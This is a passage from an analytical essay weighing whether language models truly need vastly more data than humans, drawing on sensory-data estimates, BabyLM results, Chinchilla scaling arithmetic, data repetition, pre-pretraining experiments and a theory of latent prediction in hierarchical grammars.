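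Patel's figure for people is plausible but a little generous. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts children's exposure at about 50 million words by age five, or 10 million a year, which is close to Patel's rate. The organisers of BabyLM, an annual competition to train models on human-sized amounts of text, assume about 100 million words by age 13. Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that very young children hear only a few million adult words a year, which would make perhaps 70 million by adulthood. Reading for an hour a day at 250 words a minute would add another 55 million words in ten years. These disagreements change the ratio of model to human data by a factor of about three, which hardly matters when the ratio starts at 100,000.

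A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure sample efficiency, because the table doesn't compare people and models at the same level of performance. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, and no teenager can do all that. The table therefore exaggerates the gap for those skills, and understates it for anything people can do that models still can't, since even 33 trillion tokens weren't enough.

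### Data from the senses

Children also learn by watching, listening and handling things, and in bits this adds up to far more than any text. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in more than 50 times as much data as a large model's training text contains. He assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 80 bits a second, but Koch and colleagues measured guinea pig retinas in 2006 and found a rate closer to 10.

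If we use the lower figure and allow for the overlap between the two eyes' views, a child takes in about 12 million bits a second. Over the 200 million seconds a child is awake before age 12, that adds up to 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A training set of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits if each token carries 4 bits, so the child receives about 15 times as many bits as the training set contains.

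Patel gets the opposite answer by counting differently. He estimates all sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would still leave DeepSeek's model with hundreds of times more. At 100 billion tokens, a person would get about 280 a second, and each would have to represent more than 40,000 bits from the retina. Neither count is obviously wrong, because most of what reaches the eye nearly repeats what reached it a moment before, and nobody has a good estimate of how much is left after removing the repetition.

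The better reply to this objection concerns people who get much less sensory data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, estimates that more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, though he says he hasn't checked the number. Yet people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need sight, and he says much the same of deafblind people. If the amount of sensory data explained why people need so little text, blind people should need far more text than sighted people, and they don't seem to.

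Patel goes further, arguing that deaf people who only sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and are still fully intelligent. He cites no study, and the token count is doubtful because signing is language too. A deaf child with fluent signing parents might take in as much language as a hearing child.

The argument from blindness shows that people don't need most of the sensory data, but not that they could do without all of it. A blind child learns what "cup" means by holding one and drinking from it, and Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind person, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. A little contact with the world, through any of the senses, might make words much easier to learn. A model trained only on text has to work out what a cup is from how people write about cups.

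### What evolution could have supplied

Another common defence of language models, similar to Nesov's point about natural selection, is that evolution served as pretraining for humans, so the count of data humans use starts too late.

Patel replies that the genome is too small for evolution to have stored anything like a trained network in it. He gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, but 3 billion base pairs at two bits each take up only 750 megabytes, which strengthens his argument. The 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's larger model would take up about a thousand times as much space, even at 4 bits each. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for the brain's learning procedure and good loss functions (what the brain tries to minimise as it learns), and that the equivalent of training still happens within a lifetime.

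He's right about the weights, but a prior doesn't have to be a set of weights. The genome is small compared with a language model but fairly large compared with the language a person takes in. If a token carries about 4 bits, a person takes in about a billion bits of language by adulthood, and the genome has 6 billion. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and only 1 or 2 percent of it codes for proteins. Still, even a tenth of it would hold more than half as many bits as that language. English vocabulary couldn't have evolved as part of the genome, but a tendency to attend to faces and voices, expect objects to persist, or enjoy finding out new things could have.

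How this affects premise 3 depends on what kind of help evolution gave. If evolution mainly found a better way of learning, people show that such a method exists, and engineers might copy it. If it mainly supplied knowledge about the world, a network's need for more data isn't evidence that its learning method is worse. The size of the genome doesn't settle which is right.

Patel's second reply doesn't depend on the genome. He argues that even if pretraining only gives a model what evolution gave people, the model should then learn new skills from little data, as an educated adult does. Instead, companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill, even for polishing Word documents. This is suggestive, but a firm that sells the same skill to millions of users will pay for reliability long after the model has learned the basics, so the amount of data companies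 buy doesn't show the minimum a model needs.

### A video game without the familiar cues

In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much prior knowledge helps people play a simple platform game, in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids monsters and fetches a key to open a door. They changed how the game looked without changing how it worked. In some versions, plain coloured blocks replaced the ladders, spikes and keys. In others, distracting blocks covered the screen, textures hid which surfaces the figure could stand on, things that behaved alike looked different, or the whole game was turned on its side so that gravity seemed to point the wrong way.

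Most of these changes slowed players down considerably. When Dubey and colleagues masked the main cues about objects all at once, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players moved almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising which moves worked. A curiosity-driven artificial agent, playing a smaller version of the game, was hardly affected when ladders and monsters no longer looked like ladders and monsters, because it had no prior knowledge of them. It did slow down when similar things no longer looked similar.

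So players' prior knowledge was worth at least a factor of ten in this game, and probably more, because even in the hardest version they kept their eyesight, their sense of space and their expectation that things don't vanish. It is therefore unfair to compare a person's first hour on a game with that of a network that starts from random parameters.

However, it doesn't show where the knowledge came from. Nobody is born knowing what a key is for, so much of the knowledge must come from experience, which should count as part of a person's data. A factor of ten is also much smaller than a factor of 100,000.

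In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues wrote a program with built-in notions of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned Atari-style games about as quickly as people do. This supports the idea that the right priors can account for most of the difference between people and models, at least in simple games. But as Byrnes has pointed out, the program doesn't use deep learning, so it doesn't show that a neural network with the same priors could learn as quickly.

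### Learning to drive

Both sides favour driving as an example. Patel says a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours and that, even counting 16 years of earlier experience, this is three or four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

The figures for miles driven only partly support this. Sixteen years contain about 88,000 waking hours. Waymo's cars have driven roughly 200 million miles without a driver, which at 30 miles an hour would take 6.7 million hours, or about 75 times as long. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its system driving and a person supervising, which at the same speed would take about 3,800 times as long. Miles driven are only a rough measure of training data, because neither company is likely to train on every mile and Waymo also uses billions of simulated ones.

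The usual objection to saying that people learn to drive in 20 hours is that they have already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, so they only need the 20 hours to learn steering and traffic rules.

Byrnes accepts this but argues that the example still works. He imagines letting a general learning algorithm roam virtual worlds, watch videos and read books for the equivalent of 18 years, then giving it 30 hours in a real car. If any known algorithm could become a competent driver this way, he says, a company would have done it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. He concludes that brains can do something that no existing algorithm can, even with the same data available.

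A defender of existing methods replied to him that the obstacle may be the car's hardware, since the driving program has to fit on a small onboard computer. A Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory. The defender gave about 60 percent odds that a greatly enlarged version of a current algorithm, one that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would need more than a thousand times the memory. Two years is much more than 30 hours but much less than 16 years, so if the guess is right, much of this gap comes from hardware. However, the defender agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing.

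Byrnes's argument is the fairest version of the comparison, since it also gives the machine experience equivalent to a childhood. Its weak point is the inference that nobody could do this because nobody has. Simulating eighteen years of experience would be expensive, and the resulting model would be too large to run in a car, which could explain why nobody has done it. Even so, the burden of proof falls on anyone who says that priors and experience explain the whole gap. They should be able to name an algorithm that would close it with the same experience, and so far the best answer is an untested extrapolation.

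### Learning from the prompt

All these comparisons treat pretraining as the model's education. *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, a short reply to Patel, accepts the number but argues that it measures "the wrong loop". Pretraining is the outer loop. In the inner loop, the trained model learns from its prompt, which can be quick. A frontier model can often pick up an invented notation from a single example, use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its manual once, and follow a codebase's conventions within a session.

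If the inner loop is the right comparison, models need only slightly more data than people for some skills, or even less, since few programmers learn a library from one reading. This is a serious objection to applying the 100,000 to 1 ratio to everything models learn.

Unlike a person, a model loses what it learns in the inner loop when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves it and puts it back in a prompt. At Patel's rate, a person takes in about 40,000 tokens a day, so even a million-token prompt holds only 25 days of language. We can't tell from a model's quick success with a manual whether it could learn in this way what a medical student learns in six years.

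The inner loop also takes a lot of text to build. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads, small circuits that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in its prompt, appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That's 10 to 20 times what Patel's adult has taken in, and roughly 40 to 75 times what a five-year-old has heard. Five-year-olds can already pick up a new word after hearing it a few times. So even counting only the text needed to make a fast learner, there is still a gap, though for this basic mechanism it is a factor of tens rather than hundreds of thousands. Human-level learning from context presumably takes much more text.

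### Training on a child's share of text

Researchers can avoid most problems with ratios by fixing the amount of text and testing what a model learns from it. The BabyLM challenge has done this since 2023. Entrants may use up to 100 million words in its Strict track and up to 10 million in Strict-Small.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. The organisers provide a collection made up mostly of transcribed conversations with children, children's books, film subtitles and Wikipedia articles in simple English, but entrants can substitute other text. A model may go through its text about ten times, so one in the Strict track can train on a billion words, including repeats. The organisers introduced that limit in 2025, after finding that entries that used more computation tended to do better. For 2026 they added a track for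 models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together.

These rules still give models advantages over children. Models may train on the same text repeatedly, whereas Bazin and colleagues point out that a child hears each sentence only once. The organisers' original reason for allowing repetition was that people can revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues consider this unjustified. Entrants may also use a second model as a teacher. The words it generates count towards the limit, but the far larger amount of text it trained on does not.

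The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the shed are missing" and "The keys to the shed is missing". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Individual people agree with the official answers about 90 percent of the time, and their pooled judgments agree 96 percent. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024 and learns both by predicting the next word and by filling in blanks, has the best BabyLM score that Bazin and colleagues found. It scored 81 percent when trained on 10 million words and 86 percent when trained on 100 million.

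Even that score makes the method look slightly better than it is. GPT-BERT achieved it before the limit on repetition took effect, and a third of its training text was written by a large language model.

In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-BERT within the limit as a baseline, and no entry in the Strict track beat it. Its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks. The winning entry, a diffusion model that learns by restoring hidden words, averaged 58.4, and a plain next-word model based on GPT-2 averaged 55.4. With only 10 million words, one entry beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3, using training that concentrated on the words that were hardest for it to predict.

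The 2026 figures are interim leaderboard scores. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75 percent as the best English BLiMP score posted by early May. According to *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), the official baselines for 10 million words in July were 65 percent for GPT-2 and 72 percent for a version of GPT-BERT.

A model trained on no more words than a teenager has heard therefore gets most of the way to human scores on ordinary grammar. Some 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which Meta trained on trillions of tokens. Training on thousands of times more text seems to improve scores very little on the grammar that BLiMP covers.

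Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models do hardly better than chance on a harder part of grammar, forming questions, and that increasing the training data from 10 million to 50 million words doesn't help. Children have adult-like grammar by about five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. To turn "The dog that can bark is asleep" into a question, a speaker has to move "is", the verb of the main clause. A learner who thought the rule was to move the first auxiliary verb would say "Can the dog that bark is asleep?" Linguists care about cases like this because children hear few examples that rule out the wrong rule.

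The distance is also large on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) compares the GPT-2 baseline with a new model, SubSegDeBERTa, that learns how to split words into pieces as it trains. Both had 100 million words:

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 | SubSegDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50.0 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| Basic world knowledge (EWoK) | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
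| Properties of things (COMPS) | 50.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 37.5 | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| Tracking what is in which box | 20.0 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the highest world-knowledge score on the 2026 Strict leaderboard was 59.5 at the time of checking. Charpentier and colleagues also found that their models couldn't reliably learn tasks from a prompt, and they describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children at following the unspoken rules of conversation.

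On these tests the models score so close to chance that we can't estimate from the scores how much more text they would need. It is also unclear whether a better learner could do much better with the same text. A 13-year-old knows what happens to a ball on a slope from having played with balls, and would probably do badly too after learning only from books and conversations. The argument about the senses is strongest here, because it concerns what people know rather than how clever they are.

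The BabyLM results give little sign that more childlike data would close the gap between models and people. Presenting easy text first, the most popular idea, gives no consistent benefit. No entry that used feedback from a teacher beat the best text-only entries, and no entry that added pictures beat the organisers' own baselines. One study in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* confirms that models trained on pictures and text tend to be worse at purely linguistic tasks. The choice between speech to children and encyclopedia articles also seems to matter little. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score from 4.3 million words of either.

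The failure of pictures to help is the least conclusive of these results. The image track received only one model in 2025, and the organisers think the image data they supplied, which another network had already processed, may have held entrants back. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for what a child sees.

In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child had worn on his head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match images from the video with what people were saying. Given a word and four pictures from the recordings, it chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. It had no built-in knowledge of language and was trained on only about 1 percent of the child's waking hours, so some word meanings must be learnable from very little data. But the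 network learned by matching words with images, not by predicting the next token, and the test covered only 22 words for things like balls and cars, whereas a child of 25 months is usually starting to put words into sentences.

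## Whether larger models or reused data would close the gap

A human brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses, about 60 times the number of parameters in DeepSeek's larger V4 model. People can also go back over what they remember, while developers usually train a model on most of its text only once or a few times. Models might need so much text only because they are too small or are trained on it too few times. If so, more computation could close the gap, and premise 4 would be false.

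In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that larger models would not close the gap, because under a well-known scaling law even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data a model needs only about tenfold. His arithmetic is right, but the law covers a narrower range of training methods than his argument needs.

### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

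L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters on the right are constants, which make up three terms:

- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, an estimate of the randomness of the text.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a finite network.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from having finite data.

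The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token. For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, the model-size term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16. A larger network trained on the same text could remove the 0.08 but none of the 0.16.

### What infinitely many parameters would save

Patel starts from a compute-optimal model, one with the lowest loss for its training computation. The saving follows in four steps:

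1. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. On a fixed budget, a network that is 1 percent larger has to train on about 1 percent less data.
2. At the optimum, this trade leaves the loss unchanged. The larger network lowers the term A/N^α by α percent and the missing data raises B/D^β by β percent, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
3. The two terms therefore add up to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
4. With infinitely many parameters, A/N^α disappears. A smaller amount of data D′ then gives the old loss if B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

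Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the saving is a factor of about 8.5. Whatever the value of β, the saving is always less than e^(1/α), which is about 19 for α = 0.34. This follows because ln(1 + x) is less than x for any positive x, which makes the logarithm of the saving less than 1/α.

Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. That's true if α is near 0.34, but the ceiling rises steeply as α falls, and would be about 22,000 at α = 0.1. His conclusion therefore depends on how well researchers know α, and on whether α stays the same for networks far larger than any they have trained.

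### How far to trust the formula

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' plots and found that the formula didn't fit it with the published constants. The optimizer had stopped too early, and rounding the constants had made the predictions worse. The published error bars were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. In the corrected fit, α is about 0.35 and β about 0.37. With these values, infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 7, which is less than the original constants implied.

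Even a careful fit leaves some doubt. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to run an optimizer from thousands of starting combinations of the five constants and keep the best result. The paper's subtitle mentions the "Rashomon effect", in which quite different models fit the same data about equally well.

The Chinchilla formula also assumes that the benefit of a larger network doesn't depend on how much data it has. *Skaling* (2026) drops this assumption and mostly extrapolates better. On one set of training runs, its error in predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. Dropping the assumption doesn't necessarily strengthen the argument for size, because a 2020 scaling law from OpenAI also lets size and data interact, and the same derivation gives a saving of only a little over a factor of two.

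Changing the starting point makes much more difference. Developers often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run once they are in use. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, mention ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for a compute-optimal model. For any starting point, the saving is (1 + r)^(1/β), where r is the size term divided by the data term:

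| Starting point | Saving, original constants | Saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Any compute-optimal model | 8.5 | 7 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, 16 trillion tokens | 58 | 175 |

(By the original constants Chinchilla isn't compute-optimal, which is one sign that something was wrong with them.)

Much of the saving in the last row doesn't require an enormous network. By the corrected formula, a model with 34 billion parameters would reach the same loss from about 650 billion tokens, a twenty-fifth of the text. So part of the gap between models and people results from developers' choices about cost. But most of the gap remains, because dividing 16 trillion tokens by 175 still leaves about 90 billion, roughly 350 times the 260 million tokens of language that a person takes in by adulthood.

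The most serious objection is that the formula describes only one way of training. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best use of computation, and in nearly all their runs the models saw each text once. In *Scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized*, a forum discussion of this argument, one participant replies to Patel that the formula gives only "a loose lower bound" on how sample-efficient networks could be under other methods. He compares the argument to using the poor scaling of older recurrent networks to prove that today's best models are impossible.

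He also points out that researchers could easily miss a better method. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their optimizer with weight decay overtook the version without it only about 80 percent of the way through training, so anyone who compared the two halfway would have chosen the worse one.

### Is the brain just a very large network?

Larger networks learn more from each token, so people might need less data than language models simply because their brains are larger. Both would then follow the same tradeoff between size and data. This comparison treats each synapse as roughly one parameter. Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, so they would have to grow 10 to 100 times larger to match a brain.

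The Chinchilla formula predicts that a network with 100 trillion parameters, trained on 260 million tokens, would have a loss of about 3.5 nats per token. A compute-optimal network would reach the same loss with fewer than 100 million parameters and about 2 billion tokens. That network would be smaller than the smallest version of GPT-2, which often drifted off topic within a paragraph.

Nearly all of the excess loss comes from the shortage of data. A network with a thousandth as many parameters would have a loss only about 0.07 nats higher. If this formula applied to brains, nearly all of a person's synapses would add very little to performance.

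"The same curve" could also mean only that brains and models share the exponents α and β, while the constants A and B differ. With β at 0.28, a learner whose B was about 25 times smaller would need 100,000 times less data. But the brain would then be learning more from each word for some reason other than its size, which would support premise 3 or suggest that people start with better priors.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives a different argument for the importance of size. It proposes that brains generalise well because they have far more parameters than their data seems to require, and because they learn in large, heavily regularised steps that prevent them from memorising much. Present models memorise many facts but generalise less reliably. Gwern calls the proposal speculative and describes no network trained this way at scale.

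The essay also claims that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, though older estimates, such as the 0.7 bits per character mentioned earlier, put people well ahead. If the essay is right, a loss of 3.5 nats might fairly describe a human reader, and the formula wouldn't rule out a brain-sized network as clever as a person. That wouldn't explain why people reason so much better than small models with a similar loss. Mayilvahanan and others found that models with equal loss on the same data have equal ability, which counts against such a difference, but their models were far smaller than a brain.

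Biology provides mixed evidence. The essay notes that children can develop surprisingly well after losing half their brain, and that chimpanzees seem cleverer than their brains, less than a third the size of ours, would suggest. These observations are roughly what the formula predicts for a learner that is short of data, since halving an already enormous network hardly changes its loss. But they are also some evidence against the view that people can learn from so little data because their brains are large.

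In a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Byrnes concedes that the idea of the brain as an enormous language model "hangs together". He still rejects it because brains keep learning throughout life, plan using a model of the world, and have circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer. Because of these differences, counting synapses can't show that size is what matters, though the differences don't prove that size is unimportant.

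### Reading the same text again

A developer with little text and plenty of computing power can also train on the same text repeatedly. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating a dataset up to about four times was nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text. After that, the benefit of repetition fell quickly.

The four-times limit depends on how the developer trains the model. Kim and colleagues studied how good a model could get with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as an adult has taken in. With ordinary settings, repeating the text too many times made a model worse on new text because it began to memorise. Larger networks didn't solve this, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

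Much stronger weight decay, up to about 30 times the usual amount, largely solved the problem. The best models then went through the text 8 or 16 times, and larger ones always did better. With N in billions of parameters, their loss followed

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The exponent of 1.02 is three times Chinchilla's, which means that the benefit of size runs out sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss is already within 0.04 nats of its limit. Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large network would match the standard method with 2.29 times less data, and the 1.4-billion-parameter network already matched it with 2.09 times less. So nearly all of this saving came from better settings, which let a moderately larger network help.

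Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped more. Five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each matched the standard method with 3.75 times less data. Kim and colleagues extrapolate to 5.17 times for infinitely many infinitely large networks. They got that figure by fitting a curve to the limits of other fitted curves, so the measured 3.75 is more reliable. They found similar savings when they repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict that the savings would continue with more data.

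A single network can keep most of the gains from running several at once. Kim and colleagues trained one small network on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight small networks, and it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. Their best ensemble also beat the best model trained in the ordinary way by 9 percent on average across three simple question-answering tests, so the lower loss brought some gain in ability.

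Their largest figure, a 17.5-fold reduction in data, comes from further training of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens and used together averaged 40.6 percent on mathematics tests, against 39.2 percent for one model trained on 73 billion. The comparison favors the eight copies, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the settings from an earlier paper. Smaller batches and repetition alone raised a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent. The original model had also already been trained on trillions of tokens, so the result doesn't show that a network could learn everything from so little text.

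In the 2026 NanoGPT Slowrun contest, entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing time, and the lowest loss wins. *q0* (2026) reports that its baseline method, before the paper's own improvements, did as well on 100 million tokens as a set of reference models did on a billion. This tenfold reduction in data, achieved with networks of ordinary size, is larger than the Chinchilla formula allows even for infinitely many parameters.

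The comparison overstates the new method's advantage, though, because the reference models were designed for larger datasets and probably make poor use of small ones. Their loss falls by 0.85 nats when they go from 100 million to 200 million tokens, about twice as much as the Chinchilla formula predicts. The contest still shows that the formula's limit on savings doesn't apply once developers stop optimising for computation.

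Developers can also have a model write more text based on what they already have. In 2025, Yang and colleagues described a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They trained a model to write a new document related to a given one, used it to expand the original collection, and trained another model on the result. They reported that this worked better than repeating the original text and achieved a good part of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. The method adds no new information about the world, so any gain must come from using the original text better.

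Byrnes objects to counting such savings when comparing models with people. He argues that a person replaying a memory is usually not paying attention to anything new, so the replay takes the place of fresh experience instead of adding to it. He thinks repetition is useful when text is scarce but mostly irrelevant to comparing brains with algorithms.

This objection seems too strong for premise 3, which concerns how much distinct data a learner needs. A network that reads 100 million tokens sixteen times has still learned from only 100 million distinct tokens. If that were enough to match a person, premise 3 would be false however long the training took. But the measured savings are far too small to close the gap, which is a factor of about 100,000. Models trained from scratch have reduced the data they need by a factor of about two to ten, and nobody knows whether the savings would be the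 same for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

### Training first on artificial structure

If people need little text because they start with good priors, developers could try to give a network some priors before it trains on text. One way that takes little compute is to train it first on computer-generated patterns, a stage called pre-pretraining. This is similar to using random programs and random networks to approximate Solomonoff induction, as researchers have done, but the goal here is to make a model learn ordinary language faster.

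In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated sequences of 12-by-12 grids in which each cell has one of ten states. At every step, a small neural network with random weights computes each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours. Every sequence uses a different random network, so a model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one. Lee and colleagues removed the simplest patterns by discarding sequences that a file compressor could shrink to less than half their size.

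After 164 million tokens of this, models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on ordinary text and ended with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 4 to 6 percent lower than that of models trained only on text. A 6 percent drop is about 0.06 nats of loss. They also reached the text-only models' final loss with up to 1.6 times fewer tokens, counting the artificial ones. The effect on reasoning was small. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

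Most surprisingly, the grids helped more than ten times as much high-quality web text did in the same preliminary stage. If that held up, much of what a network learns early in pretraining would have nothing to do with language, and text would be an inefficient way to teach it. Later experiments in 2026 gave several reasons to doubt this.

*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) tested another kind of artificial data, sequences of nested or interleaved brackets. An earlier paper had reported that these saved 33 percent of training tokens for English, but its largest experiment was a single run. The new paper used six European languages, two tokenizers and three random seeds for each setup. With the smallest models, brackets helped in all three runs in 7 of the 8 English setups. For the other five languages, they did so in 11 of 20 setups with one tokenizer and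 2 of 20 with the other. In many setups, changing the random seed turned a gain into a loss.

Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues reported in September 2026 that piano music and artificial grammars also help (*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*). Their best small model needed about 60 percent of the usual number of tokens to reach the same loss. But scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge did not reliably improve, and extra English text lowered the loss much more than any artificial data did.

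They also found that training first on random numbers, which have no structure, lowered the later loss slightly. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the network's parameters better starting values, rather than from what the network learns from the patterns.

An October experiment supports that explanation. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and again found that the grids helped, lowering perplexity by 5.4 percent. When they made the initial random values for the tokens much smaller, the model trained only on text improved by 9 percent and the advantage of the grids disappeared. They didn't search again for the best amount of grid training with these starting values, so a small benefit could remain.

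Stern and colleagues also compared methods that used the same total computation. Spending part of it on artificial data never gave a lower loss than spending all of it on text, even when using only text meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. Artificial data also didn't help an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. Stern and colleagues suggest that restarting the optimizer may explain the surprising comparison with web text. Earlier experiments restarted it between the two stages even when both used ordinary text, and they found that this made the text-only model worse.

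Artificial data did help when it was added to the full text budget and text was very scarce. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, models trained first on grids or brackets had a lower loss than the best text-only model, but by a billion tokens the advantage was gone. A child hears about as much language as the models had when the artificial data helped, so a few general priors may help a learner with that little language. The gains were small, however, and evolution may have supplied much richer priors than those a model learns from nested brackets.

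The models also began to get worse at predicting the artificial patterns as soon as training switched to text. Mixing the same patterns into the text throughout training prevented this but didn't clearly improve how well the models predicted language.

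## Whether predicting tokens is the cause of the inefficiency

According to premise 4, the objective causes the inefficiency, so a network trained to predict tokens needs more text than the same network would need with a better target. This can't be literally true, because Solomonoff induction also predicts the next symbol and wastes hardly any data.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. A language model learns by gradient descent, so it changes only in response to its errors in predicting tokens. If those errors contain only weak evidence about the structure behind the text, a network might learn that structure much sooner by predicting something else.

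### A grammar with hidden levels

Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) make the clearest theoretical case for this version in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*. They use an artificial language simple enough that they can calculate how many sentences a learner needs.

Each sentence starts as a single symbol at the top level. A rule replaces that symbol with a short group of symbols from the level below, other rules replace each of those, and after L levels the result is a string of tokens, which is all the learner sees. If each group has three symbols and there are five levels, a sentence has 243 tokens. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol has m rules, chosen at random when the grammar is created.

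In one example from Korchinski and colleagues, the hidden symbol "a" can turn into 000 or 101. They call these two groups synonyms because swapping one for the other changes nothing else in the sentence. To learn the grammar, a learner has to find out which groups are synonyms. It can do so because synonyms appear beside the same neighbours equally often, much as "sofa" and "couch" turn up in similar sentences.

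The amount of data this takes depends on how strong that clue is compared with random noise:

1. The grammar allows v × m groups at each level, so a particular group appears in a given place in about one sentence in vm. After P sentences, the learner has seen it there about P/(vm) times.
2. Its estimate of how often each neighbour goes with that group therefore has a random error of about √(vm/P).
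3. Two rules separate the hidden symbol behind the group from a token in the neighbouring group. Each rule chooses among m unrelated expansions, which weakens the connection by a factor of about √m. After two rules, groups that aren't synonyms differ by only about 1/m.
4. The error has to be smaller than the difference, so P has to be larger than about v × m × m², or vm³.

Each extra rule between the group and the token weakens the clue by a factor of √m. The learner then needs m times as many sentences, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of sentences. To learn higher symbols, a network that predicts tokens has to connect larger and larger groups with a single visible token, and each level adds one more rule to the path. Learning the whole hierarchy below the top symbol takes about v × m^(L+1) sentences.

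In latent prediction, the network predicts its own internal representations instead. Once it has worked out the lowest synonyms, it can give each group a label and treat the labels as a new, shorter sentence. It then predicts labels from neighbouring labels, which are only as far apart as the tokens were. Every level takes about vm³ sentences, and the same sentences will do for all of them. With v = 8 and m = 4, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the requirements are:

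| Levels | Sentences, predicting tokens | Sentences, predicting latents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,048 | 512 | 4 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 512 | 64 |
| 7 | 524,288 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 33,554,432 | 512 | 65,536 |

If language were like this grammar and had ten or eleven levels, the objective alone could explain a gap as large as the one between models and people.

Korchinski and colleagues prove the smaller figure for an algorithm that sorts groups into clusters, assuming that different hidden symbols have clearly different neighbours. In their experiments, the number of sentences the algorithm needed grew as m to the power 3.1, close to the predicted 3. For a neural network built from a stack of predictors, the power was 2.9, and grammars with three to seven levels needed about the same amount of data.

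They then tested data2vec, a 2022 method in which a network sees a text with some tokens hidden and predicts how a slowly updated copy of itself represents the full text. The amount of data the network needed grew as m to the power 2.8. When the same kind of network had to predict the hidden tokens themselves, the amount grew roughly as m⁵, as the theory predicts for a grammar with four levels.

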